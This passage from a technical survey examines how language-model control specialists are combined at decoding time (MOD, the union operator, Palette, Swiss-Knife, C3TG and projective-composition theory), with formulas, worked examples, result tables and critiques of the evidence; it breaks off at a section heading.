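Because the weights sum to one, each specialist in a mixture acts at only a fraction of its trained strength. For example, three specialists might have weights of one third each, and two replies might be equally likely under the reference model. If one specialist gives the first reply odds of 27 to 1, and the other two give even odds because the choice doesn't affect their rewards, the combined odds are the cube root of 27, or 3 to 1. With ten equally weighted specialists, nine of them giving even odds, the combined odds would be about 1.4 to 1.

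If all three specialists gave the first reply odds of 27 to 1, the combined odds would also be 27 to 1. Averaging keeps the preferences that specialists share and weakens those that only one of them has. This is a problem for anyone who wants to suppress several unrelated behaviours, because the control against insults is probably the only one that makes an insult less likely. Dividing the three rewards by three has the same effect as tripling β, so an equal mixture is the ideal model for the full sum of the rewards under a penalty three times as strong as the one used in training.

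To run k specialists at full strength, a developer gives each a weight of one and gives the reference model a weight of 1 − k. For three specialists the rule becomes

log π(y) = log π₁(y) + log π₂(y) + log π₃(y) − 2 log π_ref(y) + constant

The combined model now keeps one specialist's 27 to 1 preference unchanged. Kumar and colleagues use this rule, counting every specialist's ratio to the base model in full.

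Combining the specialists at full strength also has drawbacks. Their shared preferences multiply, so three preferences of 27 to 1 become 19,683 to 1. If fine-tuning made all three specialists a little wordier or quicker to refuse, the mixture applies that change three times. Errors multiply too, especially for rare tokens, and the system must run the reference model alongside the specialists.

A developer can choose any total between these extremes. If the specialists' weights sum to s, the reference model gets 1 − s. But with the total fixed at one, as in MOD, the weights can't work as separate dials, for the same reason as when Dekoninck and colleagues divide by the total strength. (Weights can also be negative, and a negative weight on a safety specialist reverses it, making replies more harmful.)

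### Summaries, helpful replies and safety

Shi and colleagues compared MOD with weight merging, which averages the specialists' parameters to make a single model, and joint retraining, which trains a new model on the weighted sum of the rewards.

For summaries of Reddit posts, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, on a summarisation dataset to get the reference model. They then used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train one specialist for summary quality and another for faithfulness to the post. They varied the weights in steps of 0.1 and plotted the two scores against each other. For a given score on one reward, MOD usually scored higher on the other than weight merging and joint retraining did.

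The helpful-assistant experiment used the same model, fine-tuned on dialogues from Anthropic, and specialists trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. MOD beat weight merging on every pair of rewards, but joint retraining beat MOD on harmlessness and humour. Retraining takes much more compute, since each run took 18 hours on three GPUs and produced a model for only one weighting of the rewards.

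With the three rewards weighted equally, MOD scored 0.44 on average and weight merging scored 0.39, which is the 12.8 per cent improvement reported in the abstract. The table compares these results with the scores of the individual specialists, and its last column gives the unweighted average of the three rewards.

| System | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
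| Helpfulness specialist | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Harmlessness specialist | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Humour specialist | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| MOD, equal weights | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Weight merging, equal weights | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. The specialist for helpfulness has by far the worst harmlessness score, and the specialist for harmlessness has the worst helpfulness score. Humour and harmlessness are more compatible.

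In the last column, the humour specialist alone averages 0.66, and even the harmlessness specialist alone averages slightly more than MOD's equal mixture. This is consistent with the theorem, under which MOD achieves the best weighted reward after subtracting the penalty for leaving the reference model. An equal mixture stays closer to the reference model than a single specialist does, and dilution probably explains much of its modest score. But the specialists' higher averages mean that the headline 12.8 per cent is an improvement over a weak competitor. Weight merging also won outright at three of the ten mixed weightings, all three of which gave helpfulness a weight of at least 0.4.

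In the safety experiment, the reference model was Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model. Shi and colleagues trained the specialists with DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. One specialist learned from judgements of which reply was better and the other from judgements of which was safer. MOD generally did better than weight merging under four penalties. A joint retraining method, which works only with the KL penalty, did slightly better than MOD.

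The experiments on summaries and the helpful assistant used the same reward models to train the specialists and to score the replies, so a specialist that had learned to exploit a flaw in its reward model would be scored highly for it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that higher rewards alone don't prove a method better, and they print sample replies to show that the text stays close to the reference model's. None of these experiments combines several controls against undesired behaviours. The closest examples are the specialists for harmlessness and safety, but each was combined with specialists for qualities the developer wanted more of.

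### When the specialists are imperfect

The derivation assumes that every specialist has reached the ideal solution of its own training problem, which real training never quite does. Shi and colleagues bound the resulting loss. Let L be the largest gap, over all replies, between the log-probability that a trained specialist gives a reply and the one its ideal version would give. Let C be an upper limit on the KL divergence of the reference model from every specialist, trained or ideal. With the KL penalty, the product of the trained specialists then falls short of the best achievable value by at most

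2 × exp(C) × L

with the shortfall measured in units of β. If the specialists are perfect, L is zero and nothing is lost. Shi and colleagues argue that C is small in practice, because the penalty and early stopping keep specialists near the reference model.

The bound is loose, however. An error of 0.01 in the log-probability of each token, always in the same direction, adds up to an L of 2 over a reply of 200 tokens. If C is 1, the bound is then about 10.9. A difference of one unit changes the odds between two replies by a factor of 2.7, so a bound of 10.9 rules out very little. The bound also applies only to the product over whole replies, not to the greedy rule.

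Shi and colleagues also tested mixing imperfect specialists. They trained three from Mistral 7B, for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, and deliberately stopped early. Under the KL penalty, the equal mixture averaged 59.5 over five rated qualities, compared with 59.0 for the best specialist and 57.8 for weight merging. Under one of the alternative penalties, the mixture averaged 56.0 and the helpfulness specialist alone averaged 57.2. Mixing the unfinished specialists did no great harm, but it didn't reliably beat using the best one.

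### Protecting the worst-served objective

MOD leaves the choice of weights to the user, who may not know what they should be. A weighted sum can also be high even when one of its parts is low. In the table above, MOD's equal mixture has a higher average than weight merging but a lower minimum (0.15 against 0.22).

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, let the system choose the weights to raise whichever objective is doing worst. They treat generation as a game between two players. One picks the next stretch of text to maximise the weighted value of all the objectives, with a penalty for departing from the reference model. The other picks the weights to minimise that value, which shifts weight onto the objectives that are doing badly.

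Here, an objective's value is the predicted reward for the finished reply if the reference model wrote the rest. For any fixed weights, the best choice of text has the same form as before, the reference model's probability times the exponential of a weighted sum. Substituting this solution into the game leaves a convex problem in the weights alone, which has no misleading local minima and which simple iteration can solve. At the solution, every objective with a weight above zero has the same expected value, and any objective with zero weight has an expected value at least as high. One parameter sets how strongly the system concentrates on the worst objective, from nearly equal weights at low settings to almost all the weight on one objective at high settings.

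The weights therefore change from prompt to prompt and even within a reply. The developer no longer sets the strength of each control, as they would with a dial. The rewards must also share a scale, because otherwise comparing them to find the worst one means little. In a test with five objectives, Son and colleagues first normalised the rewards to make them comparable.

The experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small chat model from Google. GPT-4o judged the replies to prompts that called for both helpfulness and harmlessness. A reply won if the lower of its two scores was higher than the lower score of the unsteered model's reply. The robust method won 59.1 per cent of the time, and the same procedure with fixed equal weights won 57.6 per cent. Even over all 1,024 test prompts, a gap of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance. MOD and weight merging both had a lower worst-case reward than the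 equal-weights procedure, but that procedure drew 16 candidates for every stretch of text and MOD wrote only one.

The test with five objectives most clearly shows the method's purpose. Equal weights improved the other objectives but reduced safety, while the robust weights improved safety with little loss on the others. With up to ten human values as objectives, such as autonomy and compassion, the robust method consistently did better than equal weights. But both did worse as the number of objectives grew, as one would expect if the objectives compete.

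### Choosing among candidates instead of adding logits

In practice, Son and colleagues select among sampled blocks of text instead of adding logits. The reference model generates 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens each, the value models score every block for every objective, and the program keeps the block with the highest weighted score. It then repeats the process from the end of that block.

Adding logits changes the probability of every token before the program picks one, whereas scoring candidates lets an unsteered model write blocks of text and then selects among them. In the earlier example, a scorer would receive the cruel joke as well as the opening "Here's a joke", so it could reject the block. Because an unsteered model writes every block, scoring also avoids the meaningless fragments that extreme probability ratios can produce. A scorer can also have a different vocabulary from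 the model that writes, while the models in MOD must all divide text into the same tokens.

However, a scorer can only choose among the candidates the model generates. If they all flatter the user, it will pick the least flattering one. If a wanted continuation has a probability of 1 per cent, a set of 16 candidates will contain it about 15 per cent of the time. A control that works directly on the probabilities and multiplies the continuation's odds by 27 would raise its chance to 21 per cent, with only one continuation generated. Generating the extra candidates is also slow. The robust method took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, against 0.32 for the unsteered model. Choosing the weights added little to that time, since the same procedure with fixed weights took 3.14 seconds.

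*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, September 2026) combines this approach with MOD's way of recovering a reward. It uses DPO to train three specialists, for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, each as a small set of extra parameters on top of Qwen2.5-7B. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, proposes seven candidates for the next step of the reply, and the specialists only score them. Each specialist's score is the log of the ratio of its own probability to the unmodified 7B model's, averaged over the tokens. This is the reward formula from MOD's derivation, applied to a few candidates instead of the whole vocabulary.

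Karmakar and colleagues prove that a specialist's influence on the choice is proportional to its weight times the spread of its scores, so a specialist whose scores vary widely between candidates has more influence than its weight suggests. In their system, equal weights would have given harmlessness about 52 per cent of the influence, helpfulness 39 per cent and honesty 9 per cent. They therefore rescale each specialist's scores within every set of seven candidates to the same mean and spread. The program then compares the candidates in a series of pairs and draws the winner at random, with a bias towards the best. Half of each comparison depends on how fluent the text is according to the smaller model. In a run on half of the test prompts, removing the rescaling lowered an overall score for quality, safety and honesty from 0.741 to 0.524.

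On all 120 prompts, each run at seven weightings, *Swiss-Knife* scored 0.797 overall, against 0.750 for the unsteered 7B model. This comparison is imperfect because *Swiss-Knife* generates its text with the 3B model, which Karmakar and colleagues didn't score on its own, so some of the gain may come from the change of model.

Changing the weights had very little effect. Across the seven weightings, the overall score varied by 0.028, while the score of the unsteered model, which ignores the weights, varied by 0.030. The honesty score was lower with all the weight on honesty (0.649) than with the weight split equally between helpfulness and harmlessness (0.694). Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that the steering is weak. Such a system may well improve replies, but it gives users hardly any control over the trade-off between behaviours.

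MOD did poorly in the same comparison, scoring 0.474 and refusing 66.6 per cent of prompts, but a fault in the implementation is a more likely cause than a failure of the method. When one specialist has all the weight, MOD and weight merging both reduce to using that specialist alone, so they should perform alike. Yet with all the weight on helpfulness and the same sampling settings, MOD's quality score was 0.363 and weight merging's was 0.714.

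*Swiss-Knife* can swap one specialist for another in 0.05 milliseconds, which makes it fully modular. But it generates only 2.13 tokens per second, compared with 8.08 for MOD and 24.5 for the unsteered model.

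## The view that behaviours overlap and controls conflict

Critics of simple addition argue that a control against insults also affects other behaviours, whereas treating controls as dials, or as rewards to trade off, assumes that it affects little else. Control models learn from text, and text that shows one behaviour usually shows others as well, so a control's logits reflect all of them and not only the one in its label.

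Yang and colleagues give the example of combining a model that replies formally with one that speaks in a child's tone. A child's tone is also informal, so adding the second model cancels part of the first model's effect, and the reply is less formal than the developer wanted. The arithmetic used to combine the models is correct, but the second model also reduces formality, which isn't part of its label.

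Rewards trade off because their goals conflict. Controls can conflict even when their goals are compatible, if the behaviours they steer overlap. For example, a reply can easily avoid both insults and flattery, yet a control against one may partly undo a control against the other.

### What a control learns besides its label

Suppose an expert has learned perfectly from civil comments and an anti-expert from insulting ones. By Bayes' rule, at any point in a text,

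P⁺(v) / P⁻(v) = constant × P(civil | v) / P(insulting | v)

The right-hand side is the odds that a comment in the training set is civil, given that it continues with the token v. So the pair raises the probability of every token that makes a comment more likely to be civil, whatever the reason. If the insulting comments are also blunter, or mostly about politics, the control makes blunt or political text less likely too.

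In the earlier example with "great", "flawed" and "stupid", the insult and flattery controls together left "flawed" with a probability of 0.667 and "great" with 0.278. Now suppose that the insult control learned from blunt comments and so also halves the weight of "flawed", a blunt but honest word. With both controls on, "flawed" drops to 0.500 and "great" rises to 0.417. On the log-odds scale, the insult control has cancelled exactly half of the flattery control's effect on "great" against "flawed". These numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning, not measured.

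Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found that four ways of reducing toxicity, including GeDi, also steer GPT-2 away from African-American English and from words such as "gay" and "Muslim", and do so more at higher strengths. They attribute this to the toxicity labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for toxic language, and many toxic comments mention minorities because they attack them. The control therefore learns to associate the dialect and identity words with toxicity.

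Topic and sentiment also overlap. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation with Disentangled Counterfactual Augmentation* that world and business stories in AGNews, a standard collection of news articles, tend to be negative because they report wars and inflation. A control trained to write about business is therefore likely to make the text more negative too.

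Overlap can also help. *LingGen* (2024) measures how controlling one linguistic feature changes the error on another, and finds that setting a target reading time improves control over word length and character count. That experiment used one model trained on all the features, so it shows that attributes interact but does not show how separately trained controls would interact.

### The union operator

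Dekoninck and colleagues designed their union operator to blend personas that a sum blends badly. In a sum, a token to which one model gives a near-zero probability stays improbable unless the other model has a very high weight. The union takes the larger of the two log-probabilities for each token and then rescales. When the question was what a UFO is, the sum of a human-prompted and an alien-prompted model produced a mostly human answer, while the union produced an answer between the two personas.

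The operator becomes a repair for overlap when a developer subtracts it. Let M be the base model and T a model of the unwanted behaviour. The formula is M − λ union(T, M), and the KL theorem divides the result by the total strength, 1 − λ. This gives two cases:

if T(v) ≤ M(v): log P(v) = log M(v) + constant

if T(v) > M(v): log P(v) = log M(v) − [λ / (1 − λ)] × log [T(v) / M(v)] + constant

Plain subtraction, M − λT, applies the second line to every token. It therefore penalises tokens that T makes more probable and also boosts tokens that T makes less probable, even those unrelated to the behaviour. The union removes that boost. The next table shows both methods on the three-token example, with a toxic model that gives "stupid" a higher probability than "great".

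| Token | Base model | Toxic model | Plain subtraction, λ = 0.6 | Union, λ = 0.6 | Union, λ = 0.96 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "great" | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.849 | 0.588 | 0.625 |
| "flawed" | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.129 | 0.353 | 0.375 |
| "stupid" | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.022 | 0.059 | 0.000 |

Plain subtraction suppresses the insult but also turns the reply into flattery, because the toxic model rarely produces "great". The union keeps "great" and "flawed" at their original ratio of 5 to 3. It suppresses "stupid" less at the same λ, but a developer can raise λ to 0.96 without changing that ratio. Plain subtraction at 0.96 would give "great" nearly all the probability.

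However, the repair works on individual tokens rather than behaviours. At λ = 0.96, the multiplier λ / (1 − λ) is 24, so even a slight preference in the toxic model leads to a severe penalty. If the toxic model assigned "flawed" a probability of 0.33 instead of 0.30, and "great" 0.17, the union would cut the probability of "flawed" to 0.057. The union therefore still penalises blunt or dialect words if the toxic model slightly favours them.

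### The union operator against toxicity

Dekoninck and colleagues tested the formulas on 2,000 toxic messages from 4chan's Politically Incorrect board. Each system replied in at most about 32 tokens, and the Perspective API scored the replies for toxicity. The toxic model was the base model with an added sentence describing the conversation as threatening or sexually explicit and full of stereotypes and profanity. The only trained control was a toxicity classifier. The table gives average toxicity, with perplexity under the unsteered model in brackets.

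| Formula | Llama-2-13b | Pythia-12b | MPT-7b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered | 0.288 (13.46) | 0.264 (22.90) | 0.269 (19.77) |
| Classifier only | 0.234 (14.71) | 0.212 (24.36) | 0.241 (20.57) |
| Plain subtraction, λ = 0.6 | 0.208 (12.73) | 0.183 (32.38) | 0.190 (23.07) |
| Union, λ = 0.96 | 0.201 (11.08) | 0.170 (22.87) | 0.193 (19.67) |
| Union, λ = 0.96, and classifier | 0.172 (11.40) | 0.148 (23.93) | 0.174 (20.33) |
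| Union, λ = 0.99, and classifier | 0.162 (12.85) | 0.150 (28.01) | 0.174 (24.82) |

The union alone reduces toxicity about as much as plain subtraction, though slightly less on MPT-7b. It does better on perplexity, especially with Pythia, where plain subtraction raises perplexity by about 40 per cent and the union leaves it unchanged. This fits the explanation that the union avoids disturbing irrelevant tokens. When GPT-4 was asked to choose the less toxic and more relevant reply, it chose the union on Llama 40 per cent of the time and plain subtraction 38 per cent, a negligible difference. The gaps on the other two models were eight or nine points.

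Adding the classifier gives the largest further improvement. It acts at full strength in both cases, as it does alone, because the formula divides its listed weights of 0.04 and 0.01 by 1 − λ. A prompted control and a trained one can therefore combine well when both push against the same behaviour. The experiment doesn't show whether a union would keep the toxicity control from affecting a second behaviour, such as flattery.

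### How *Palette of Language Models* derives its coefficients

Yang and colleagues try to repair overlap by giving each control a coefficient that changes from token to token. In their derivation, each attribute model draws a token, A₁ from one and A₂ from another, and the system then outputs a token Z. For any token x, the law of total probability gives

P(Z = x) = λ₁ P(A₁ = x) + λ₁′ P(A₁ ≠ x)

Here λ₁ is the probability that the system outputs x when the first model has drawn x, and λ₁′ is the same probability when the first model has drawn something else. A similar equation holds for the second model. A third equation, for both models together, has four terms, one for each combination of the models drawing x or not. Yang and colleagues assume that the two draws are independent so that they can write these terms as products such as P(A₁ = x) P(A₂ = x).

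They then add the three equations and take logarithms. The logarithm of a weighted average is at least the weighted average of the logarithms, so this step gives a lower bound. They use this bound as an approximation and don't estimate the error.

Overlap enters as conditional mutual information, which measures how much one model's draw reveals about the other's once the output is known:

I(A₁; A₂ | Z) = Σ P(a₁, a₂, z) log { P(a₁, a₂ | z) / [P(a₁ | z) P(a₂ | z)] }

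It is zero when the draws are independent given the output. Setting it to zero fixes the probability λ₁₂ that the system outputs x when both models have drawn it:

λ₁₂ = λ₁ λ₂ / P(Z = x)

After substitution and further approximations, each attribute model's log-probability for x gets the coefficient

c = 1 + 1 / P(A = x)

multiplied by a strength that the developer chooses. The formula also includes the base model and a small term for the probability of *not* drawing x. In a test on sentiment, varying the weight of that extra term only made the scores fluctuate around the result without it.

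### Problems with the derivation

Yang and colleagues justify independence by saying that the models are separate neural networks. This makes the draws independent, but not necessarily the attributes. For example, two identical copies of one model, sampled separately, give independent draws even though their attributes overlap completely.

The condition on λ₁₂ is also sometimes impossible to satisfy. If each model's draw of x makes the system output x 60 per cent of the time, and x has an overall probability of 0.3, then λ₁₂ would have to be 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1.2, but a probability can't exceed one. The condition can hold only if λ₁λ₂ is at most P(Z = x), so two controls can't both have a strong influence over a rare token.

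A more serious problem is that the final coefficient for one model doesn't depend on the other, so it can strengthen an attribute but can't account for overlap between attributes. An earlier line of the derivation includes a sum over the other attributes, but Yang and colleagues replace it with a multiple of the model's own λ because the two have the same order of magnitude. As a result, the coefficient for a child's tone is the same whether the other control is for formality or for the solar system as a topic.

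The experiments don't use this coefficient either. As P(A = x) approaches zero, c grows without limit, so Yang and colleagues put the probability through a sigmoid function first, which gives

c = 2 + exp(−P(A = x))

The sigmoid version of the coefficient ranges only from about 2.37 for a token with probability 1 to 3 for a token with probability 0, and it exceeds 2.9 for every token with a probability below 0.1. Suppose an attribute model gives one token a probability of 0.5 and another 0.01, and the strength is 1. The difference between their weighted log-probabilities is 3.9 under plain addition. It would be 463 with the derived coefficient, but it is only 11.96 with the sigmoid version, close to the 11.74 that plain addition gives when the strength is tripled. Yang and colleagues prove that their rule expresses an attribute more strongly than plain addition at the same nominal strength,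 but plain addition also expresses it more strongly when the strength is increased.

The sigmoid version also sharpens the distribution, because the formula divides by a total calculated with the smallest possible coefficient, 2.37, although most tokens have a coefficient close to 3. With two controls at a strength of 1, the weights on an improbable token sum to about 1.22 instead of 1. This favours likely tokens, which lowers perplexity by itself.

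### What *Palette* achieves in tests

On toxicity, the method did better than the union formula with one base model and worse with two others. Yang and colleagues used the same set-up as Dekoninck and colleagues, except that Llama-2-7b replaced the 13b model. They combined three prompts, for low toxicity, positive sentiment and fluency.

| Method | Llama-2-7b | Pythia-12b | MPT-7b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
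| Unsteered | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.266 |
| Plain subtraction, λ = 0.6 | 0.215 | 0.176 | 0.200 |
| Union, λ = 0.96 | 0.199 | 0.179 | 0.204 |
| *Palette* | 0.159 | 0.186 | 0.213 |

The improvement on Llama is substantial, but the union formula had only one prompt, and the comparison left out the formula's stronger version, which uses a classifier.

The multi-attribute experiment tests overlap more directly. Yang and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b the first 32 tokens of film reviews and combined a sentiment prompt with a toxicity prompt. The sentiment prompt specified a very positive continuation. The toxicity prompt ruled out threats and profanity but also specified "a slight negative sentiment", which conflicted with the sentiment prompt. They varied the strength of the toxicity prompt from 0.1 to 1.0 times that of the sentiment prompt.

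On average, *Palette* scored 0.556 for positive sentiment, compared with 0.533 for plain addition and 0.442 for a union formula. With the sentiments reversed, *Palette* beat plain addition by 1.3 points. Its perplexity was less than half that of plain addition (6.56 against 15.51 in the positive test), probably in part because of the sharpening.

The planted conflict did very little harm, even to plain addition. As the toxicity prompt became ten times stronger, plain addition's sentiment score fell only from 0.543 to 0.534. *Palette*'s fell from 0.565 to 0.544, so its lead did not grow. If the lead came from resolving overlap, it should have grown. When Yang and colleagues changed the toxicity prompt to agree with the sentiment prompt, plain addition's score rose by only about 0.6 per cent on average.

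The paper reports sentiment and perplexity for this experiment but not toxicity, so a reader can't tell whether the better sentiment came with worse control of toxicity. Another run added a child's tone, again with some negative sentiment in the prompt, and also measured sentiment. No experiment tested the motivating example, a conflict between a child's tone and formality.

The nearest thing to a test comes from Dekoninck and colleagues, who combined a formal prompt and a simple one in the same formula. Formality still rose smoothly as the strength of the formal prompt increased. The simple prompt may well have lowered formality at every setting, but it didn't stop the control from working.

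### Trained controls that conflict

All of these tests rely mainly on prompts. Li, Yang and colleagues (*C3TG*, 2025) fine-tuned a separate Llama 2 model for each attribute and combined the models as a weighted product. They expected conflicts to remain, so they used classifiers to score the text and another Llama 2 model to write instructions for revising it. The revision has three stages, and a penalty discourages changes to attributes that are already right.

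On short everyday stories, the product alone achieved 65.2 per cent attribute accuracy, and revision raised this to 90.4 per cent. In the same comparison, Dekoninck and colleagues' model arithmetic, which also adds logits, scored 87.5 per cent without revision. The product's low score is therefore probably due more to the particular models or weights it used than to adding logits.

Two smaller tests were designed to make the controls conflict. In one, the requested intensities were 0.7 for fear and 1.0 for joy. In the other, they were 0.7 each for romance and love, which overlap. Error is the average distance between the requested and measured intensities, and drift is the average change across all unrequested attributes.

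| Method | Error, fear and joy | Drift, fear and joy | Error, romance and love | Drift, romance and love |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model arithmetic | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Prompting | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| *C3TG* | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

Model arithmetic overshot when the attributes were similar, as one would expect if romance and love controls both make the same words more likely. Its drift is large for scores that run from 0 to 1, but Li and colleagues don't report the drift for each control alone, so it is unclear how much comes from combining them. *C3TG* also revises its text to satisfy classifiers, which gives it an advantage in any test that classifiers score.

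### Matched training data

Defenders of addition can accept all this and blame the training data. By the Bayes formula, a pair of control models affects only features that predict the label. If blunt words are four times as common in the insulting comments as in the civil ones, the control divides their probability by four at a strength of 1, but if they are equally common in both, it has no effect on them. An expert and an anti-expert trained on data that match in topic, dialect and bluntness should therefore reduce only the insults.

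DExperts gives this reply some support, since its text was more fluent when the anti-expert was paired with a matched expert than when it was used alone. But training both models on comments from the same source cancels only what the toxic and civil comments have in common. Dialect is more common in the comments marked as toxic, so it would not fully cancel.

In the study of news topics, Liu and colleagues compared balanced data with unbalanced data, in which 70 per cent of the articles on every topic were negative. They trained nine systems to control sentiment, topic and toxicity together, and eight had a higher average score with balanced data. The best of the earlier systems rose from 86.2 to 92.2 per cent, but it works on a model's internal representation of a text. The methods closest to adding separate controls hardly benefited. PPLM rose from 70.7 to 71.0 per cent, and GeDi fell from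 82.3 to 81.4 per cent, with better sentiment control but worse topic control. The balanced set came from an earlier study, so the two sets may also differ in other ways.

Developers can correct some data imbalance without collecting new text. The MAGIC system does this by sampling rare combinations more often and constructing artificial examples with the opposite sentiment inside the model's representation. On the unbalanced data, removing both measures lowered its average score from 92.6 to 88.5.

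*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found dialect and identity biases in models trained on filtered text, and likewise argues that less biased classifiers might avoid the trade-off. Xu and colleagues also recommend better datasets, but warn that careful annotation costs more and that methods for training on biased data are far from perfect.

Matching has limits that better annotation won't remove. Informality is part of what people mean by a child's tone, so a developer who balanced the data for formality would train a different control. Even where matching is possible, developers must know in advance which features matter. A team that trains an insult control can't balance its data for a flattery control that another team will add a year later, unless it labels flattery now. Matching also requires examples of many combinations of features. Four topics, two dialects and two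 levels of bluntness make 16 combinations, and each needs both insulting and civil examples.

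## When adding controls is mathematically exact

Suppose a team has matched its training data so well that each control model differs from the base model only in its labelled behaviour. Whether the controls keep their intended effects when added together is then a mathematical question, and researchers working on image generators have given a careful answer.

### Projective composition

Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, studied diffusion models, which make an image by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. People combine, for example, a model trained on photographs of their dog with one trained on oil paintings to get an oil painting of the dog. Under the usual definitions of combination, the combined model can't produce any image that one of the separate models would never produce, although people often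 combine models to get such images.

In their own definition, the user names a function for each model that extracts the aspect to preserve, such as the content of an image or its style. A combined distribution is a *projective composition* if each extracted aspect is distributed exactly as it is in the output of the model it comes from. For two text controls, this is separable control at fixed strengths, meaning that the insult rate with both switched on equals the rate with the insult control alone, and likewise for flattery.

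Sometimes no such distribution exists. Suppose a flattery control leaves 20 per cent of replies calling a bad plan flawless, and a control against false claims leaves 10 per cent of replies with a false claim in them. Calling a bad plan flawless is a false claim, so no distribution can match both figures. (A developer would be content with 10 per cent or less of each, so missing the definition isn't always a practical failure.)

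The rule for combining the models multiplies a shared background distribution b by each model's ratio to it:

combined(x) ∝ b(x) × [p₁(x) / b(x)] × [p₂(x) / b(x)] × …

This is the formula for control models with every strength set to one and the background used as every anti-expert. Bradley and colleagues prove that it gives a projective composition if each model differs from the background only in its own set of pixels and these sets are independent of one another.

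One experiment tested this on simple scenes, with models that each draw one object at one fixed place. With an empty scene as the background, combining several models could produce all the objects, though quality fell as the number grew because objects shadow and hide each other. Combining the same models failed when the background was instead scenes with one object in a random place, and attempts at many objects often produced none. This is probably because a model that draws only at the top left, for example, makes every other place emptier than this background does, so each added model suppresses the objects the others draw.

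The same thing could happen with text. A specialist fine-tuned on a narrow range of text gives lower probability than a general base model to whatever its training data lacked, including the behaviours that other specialists should produce. A matched anti-expert is a better background than the base model for the same reason that the empty scene was.

### The proof for language models

Kumar and colleagues extended the theory to language models, replacing pixels with positions in the text. Their theorem assumes that the positions divide into separate groups, one for each specialist and one for the remaining positions. Each specialist must match the base model outside its own group, and the groups must be independent of one another.

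The proof looks at one position at a time. At a position in the first specialist's group, every other specialist agrees with the base model, so its ratio is one for every token. The formula becomes

b(v) × [p₁(v) / b(v)] × 1 × 1 × … = p₁(v)

The result is the first specialist's distribution, which already sums to one, so rescaling doesn't change it. At the leftover positions, every ratio is one, so the result is the base model's distribution. Multiplying the probabilities across all positions in the text gives each specialist's exact distribution over its own group. The argument extends to other control strengths because one raised to any power is still one. Under these assumptions, each control can be adjusted without affecting the others.

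Kumar and colleagues checked the theorem on strings of 16 characters. They trained three tiny transformers from scratch, each on 2,000 examples. The base model copies its input. One specialist copies it but replaces every A with K, and the other copies it but replaces every M with B. The combined model made both replacements correctly in every new string they tried.

To see why, suppose that where the input has an A, the base model and the M-specialist both give A a probability of 0.98 and K a probability of 0.001, while the A-specialist does the reverse. The combined weight of K is 0.98 × 0.001 / 0.001, or 0.98, and the weight of A is 0.001. The M-specialist has no effect here because its probabilities cancel with the base model's. If it had instead been trained to replace A with B, K and B would tie at 0.98, and sampling would produce each about half the time. Image models fail in a similar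 way. When Bradley and colleagues combined "photo of a dog" with "photo of a horse", they got neither properly, because both prompts determine the subject. Combining a dog with a red hat worked well.

The program always chose the most probable letter, so its perfect score shows only that the right letter ranked first every time. This could happen even if the probabilities were fairly inaccurate.

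### Skills that depend on earlier text

In most writing, the text so far affects what comes next, so Kumar and colleagues prove a second theorem without the independence assumption. It allows each specialist to depart from the base model during one stretch of text, as long as the stretches don't overlap. The start and end of each stretch can depend on what has already been written. Their example is a trigonometry proof in which one specialist applies sin²x + cos²x = 1, another applies sec²x − tan²x = 1, and the base model does the algebra in between.

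They assume that the text so far always determines which skill comes next, which is a strong assumption even for trigonometry. Their example problem is to show that (sec θ − cos θ) / (cot θ + tan θ) equals sin³θ. A student who simplifies the numerator and denominator first will reach an expression containing both 1 − cos²θ and 1 + tan²θ, and can apply either identity next. This is probably harmless, because the student can still apply the other identity afterwards. With undesired behaviours, it is less certain that the one that doesn't come first could still occur later.

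The second theorem also guarantees less than the first. It shows which model governs each stretch of text, but not that each control has the same effect as it would alone. If an insult control rewrites the opening sentence, the flattery control later acts on different text, and the amount of flattery may change.

### Whether undesired behaviours meet the condition

Insults, flattery and false claims can occur at the same position. In "Only an idiot could doubt your plan, which can't fail," "idiot" insults the critics and flatters the user, and "can't fail" is both flattering and false. At "can't", a flattery control and a control against false claims would both depart from the base model, so their effects on that word would multiply.

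Two controls that change different words still break the condition if they act at the same position. In the earlier three-token example, one control changed only "stupid" and the other only "great", but both acted on the word after "Your plan is", and the flattery control made insults more likely.

A real control model differs at least slightly from the base model at almost every position, so the condition can only hold approximately. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their theory doesn't explain why training would produce models that come close to it. (Their larger experiment combined skills in mathematics and coding, which may well separate more cleanly than insults and flattery.)

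Some evidence suggests that separately trained models overlap a good deal. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 20 copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, each with a different simple reward, such as formality, readability or variety of vocabulary. They measured how much each copy raised or lowered the log-probability of sample replies, compared with the original model. If the copies met the first theorem's condition, these changes would be uncorrelated on text from the original model, but the changes varied along about half as many effective directions as the rewards did.

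The changes to the copies' parameters, by contrast, were nearly at right angles to one another. Two control models can therefore have seemingly unrelated parameter changes and still steer the text in the same direction. The measurement is indirect, because the count of directions would also fall if a few copies changed much more than the others. The rewards also mostly concerned style.

### The theorem for styles

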